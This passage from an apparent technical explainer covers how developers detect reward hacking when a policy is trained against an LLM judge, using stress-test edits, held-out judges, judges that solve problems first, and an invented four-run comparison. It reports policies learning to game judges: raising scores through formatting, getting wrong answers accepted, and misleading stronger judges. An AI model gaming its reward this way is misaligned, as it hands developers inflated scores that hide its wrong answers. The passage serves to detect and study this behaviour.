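They also propose a measure that needs no panel. The policy answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it could help developers decide when to stop training. It can't detect a bad rubric, because it only tracks progress towards satisfying that rubric.

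### Editing responses to find what earned the score

A *stress test* edits the trained policy's responses and scores them again. One edit removes a suspicious feature but keeps the content, and another damages the content but keeps the form. The method resembles the padding test for a fixed judge, but it is used to explain a gain that has already occurred.

Suppose training raises the average score from 6.9 to 8.4. With headings and self-praise removed from the responses from before and after training, the averages are 6.8 and 7.1. The gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, so 1.2 points of it depended on the removed features. If planting a factual error in the trained policy's responses hardly changes their scores, the scores depend little on the content.

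The published accuracy figures for this method call for caution. Shihab, Akter and Sharma's 2026 paper on evaluator stress tests reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in detecting reward hacking in reinforcement learning. But the paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), attributes the same figures to six detectors that looked for anomalies in games and simulated robots. One of those detectors compared the proxy reward with the true objective, which a developer using a judge can't observe.

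Stress tests find only features that someone thought to edit, and each edit must leave the content unchanged. They would miss Zhou's exploit, because a solution with one wrong sum has no suspicious feature to remove.

### How far a held-out judge can stand in for quality

Using a different judge for evaluation avoids the errors that only the training judge makes. Zhou tested how much this helps by having several judges score the policy's wrong answers before and after training.

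| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy had trained only on the first judge's verdicts, yet all the judges became more likely to accept its wrong answers. Training on the unanimous verdict of the first three judges made this worse. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. If that judge accepts 95% of correct answers and the policy's accuracy stays at 20%, the judge's pass rate rises from 64% to 87%.

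Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that even a much stronger judge can be misled. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller judges on its scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. With judges that gave a score directly, the training score rose but the gold score eventually fell. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score rose too, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judges. The same responses did well on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where an 8-billion-parameter policy outranked much stronger models in creative writing. The smaller reasoning judges were trained partly on the gold judge's reasoning, which may explain why they shared a weakness with it, but GPT-4.1 played no part in their training.

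A held-out judge is more useful for detecting exploitation than for ruling it out. If the scores it gives fall while the training judge's scores rise, the developer has good reason to stop and investigate. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that both judges make. The developer can distinguish the two by reading responses and labelling a random sample from the latest checkpoint.

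Making the judge solve the problem first can make it far more reliable. When Zhou asked Qwen3-4B to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell to 1.2%. Telling it to recompute the answer, without committing to one first, had left the rate at 71.9%. The method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. On programming tasks, where the policy submitted the judge's preferred attempt out of 16, the method cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Zhou did not test the method on summaries or essays, which have no single answer to commit to.

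### Reading four training runs

The following results are invented. All four runs start from a policy that solves 40% of the test problems, and a hidden answer key measures accuracy. Run D has a more lenient judge than the others. The last column gives the share of training groups in which every response received the same score.

| Run | Judge's pass rate at steps 0, 200, 400 | Accuracy at steps 0, 200, 400 | Wrong answers accepted, start and end | Groups with equal scores at step 400 |
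|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 61%, 68% | 40%, 54%, 64% | 20%, 20% | 30% |
| B | 50%, 74%, 93% | 40%, 46%, 31% | 20%, 92% | 65% |
| C | 50%, 52%, 54% | 40%, 42%, 45% | 20%, 20% | 20% |
| D | 94%, 94%, 94% | 40%, 39%, 41% | 93%, 93% | 85% |

In run A, the policy's accuracy rises faster than the judge's pass rate, and the judge is no more likely to accept a wrong answer at the end than at the start.

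Run B exploits the judge. It has the largest gain in pass rate, so a developer who saw only that number would choose it. At step 200 its accuracy is still above the starting level, and a developer who stopped testing there would consider the run a modest success. But the false-acceptance rate has already risen to about 56% by then, which would be a warning.

Run C trains slowly. It ends with a pass rate of 54%, which run A reached at about step 75 with nearly the same accuracy. If C were run B with a defence added, C's higher final accuracy would not yet show that the defence works, because C has hardly begun to gain reward. The developer should train C for much longer and check whether the false-acceptance rate starts to rise.

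Run D has a saturated judge. The policy's accuracy hardly changes because most groups produce no update. The gap of about 54 points between pass rate and accuracy existed before training and stayed constant, so it isn't a sign that the policy learned to exploit the judge. Training longer would not help, and the developer needs a judge that can distinguish the policy's right answers from its wrong ones.
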